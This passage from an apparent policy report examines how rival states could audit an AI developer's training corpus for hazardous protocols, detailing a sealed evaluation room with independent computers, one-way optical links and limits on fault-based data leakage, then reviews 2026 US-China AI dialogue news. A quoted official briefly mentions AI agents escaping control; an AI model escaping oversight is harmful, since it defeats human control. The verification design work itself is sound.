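Cankaya proposes a design in which no single party has to be neutral. It uses the network taps mentioned earlier, which give the verifier hashes while the developer keeps the readable data. When the verifier picks some of these hashes, the developer must enter the matching data into a sealed evaluation room inside its own data centre.

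The room contains at least three computers from separate supply chains. The audited state trusts one, the verifying state trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Each has its own enclosure with no outside connection. For an audit of A's corpus, the design would work roughly like this:

1. B sends its hazard list through a cable that carries light in one direction only. The equipment at A's end can receive but has no laser to send anything back.
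2. Glass splitters copy the list and the developer's data, so all three computers receive identical inputs.
3. Each computer checks the data against the hashes and runs the search.
4. The computers compare their answers. If they differ, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.
5. If they agree, the answer passes through A's equipment, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back again. This removes anything that B's computer might have hidden in the timing or colour of the light. Another splitter lets B confirm that A has not changed the answer.

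Each state needs to trust only its own computer. If either state rigs its machine to give a false result, the other machine's result will differ, so A can't obtain a false "no match" certificate and B can't fabricate an accusation. The only parts both sides must trust are simple components such as splitters, which are made of fused glass fibres that either side can examine under a microscope. Cankaya considers this far more promising than trying again to build a chip that both rivals trust, because researchers have shown that a chip can be sabotaged by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the visible circuit intact.

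The fast chips that run AI models are also hard to trust. Cankaya therefore has a small, simple computer assign their work and check their results. When the computer has a chip repeat a calculation, it withholds the result the developer claimed, so the chip can't copy it. A corpus search has no claimed result to withhold, so B's small computer could instead plant documents in the corpus and check whether the fast chip finds them.

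Cankaya designed the room for random samples, but B needs a full scan, so the whole corpus would have to pass through the room. Each computer could read the corpus in less than a day, which is fast enough for a keyword search. A classifier needs much more computation, which would take a single chip up to about 3,000 days by the earlier estimate. The room might be as small as three server racks. If each party had one rack with 72 such chips, the search could take about six weeks.

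The most serious risk for A is that B's computer reads the entire corpus. It can't send out an ordinary message, but it can leak information by causing a fault on purpose. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as a leak of one bit and wants a limit on how many the parties tolerate. The limit has to be strict, because the timing of the faults can also carry information. If the computer may fail in at most two of 40 runs, there are 821 possible failure patterns, which can carry almost 10 bits.

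B takes a similar risk, since copies of its hazard list enter a computer that A built, in a building that A owns. The list is safe only while the guards keep the room sealed, and only if nobody can recover it from the machines afterwards. The two designs therefore ask the states to trust different things:

| | Neutral data centre | Evaluation room |
|---|---|---|
| Where the search takes place | In a third country | In the developer's data centre |
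| What A has to trust | Guards and a host government abroad | The seals and filters around B's computer |
| What B has to trust | The same guards and host government | Its own sensors and guards on A's territory |
| Whose chips | Chips that both sides accept | Each side's own |
| Who holds the building if the agreement collapses | The host, though A and B can wipe the computers first | A |

Both designs also need B's equipment where the developer trains its model. The taps would be difficult to use there, because the chips in a training run exchange far more data with each other than a data centre exchanges with its customers. Cankaya says the parties would have to monitor the entire cluster as one unit or tap much faster internal connections.

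Nobody has built the evaluation room. Cankaya published the plan as a working draft to attract corrections, and its open questions include how to install the computers securely and how to power them. Cankaya also considers a single room that serves several data centres, which would be easier to guard, but sensitive data would have to travel to it. If that shared room were in a third country, it would closely resemble the centre that Harack and colleagues propose, except that it would use separate computers instead of jointly approved ones.

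### Dividing the job

None of the candidates passes every test:

| Candidate | No stake | No compulsion | Resists theft | Competent | Accepted hardware | Joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International agency | Yes | If a treaty protects it, though staff remain exposed | Unproven | Would have to recruit | After joint inspection | If the treaty fixes its budget |
| Neutral state | Mostly | No, its own courts can | Doubtful against a great power | Yes in a few countries | After joint inspection | The host can close the site |
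| Joint US–China body | No, but the stakes are opposed | No | Each side guards against the other | Yes | If each brings its own | Yes, but either can walk out |
| Company or non-profit | Rarely | No | Unproven | Often | Unlikely if one country made it all | Only under a contract |
| No custodian | Not needed | Nobody outside A holds the corpus | Depends on the sealed room | Still to be built | Yes, each uses its own | A can expel B's guards |

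A and B would do best to divide the work so that no party's failure exposes everything. They could give the fingerprint to a dozen institutions and run the search in a room where each state relies on its own computer. A neutral country or an agency would then supply only the third computer and the people who read a passage when A and B dispute a match. A corrupt reader could still leak or misjudge that passage, but would never have access to the other 10 billion documents.

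The location of the room is harder to settle. A would insist that its leading developer's corpus be searched on its own territory, and B would worry about bringing its hazard list there. One compromise is to search first in A, using only entries whose exposure B could tolerate. B would take its most sensitive entries only to a neutral site, and A would send a copy of the corpus there for a few days under joint guard. A might still refuse to send the copy, and B would then have to choose between an incomplete search and the risk of exposing a spy.

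### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are discussing AI, but their public plans are much more modest than an audit. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a separate channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would trigger a warning, or what each side would have to share.

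According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. The running example, a ban on training models with hazardous laboratory protocols, would also aim to limit that spread. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. If that preference extended to verification, China might favour an international agency, though the two countries' current arrangement is closer to a joint body.

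Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents, not technical cooperation or comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then need technical staff to run the channel. He thought its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. On a smaller scale, the staff would have the same problem as a custodian, because they would have to tell a rival enough about an accident to be useful without revealing how the AI system works.

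The latest news is from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), which the Russian state outlet Sputnik published on 11 November. It reports a speech in which Bessent said that the two countries had established the dialogue and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The reported remarks do not mention inspections, verification or training data. Two governments can compare testing methods without letting anyone into a data centre. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.
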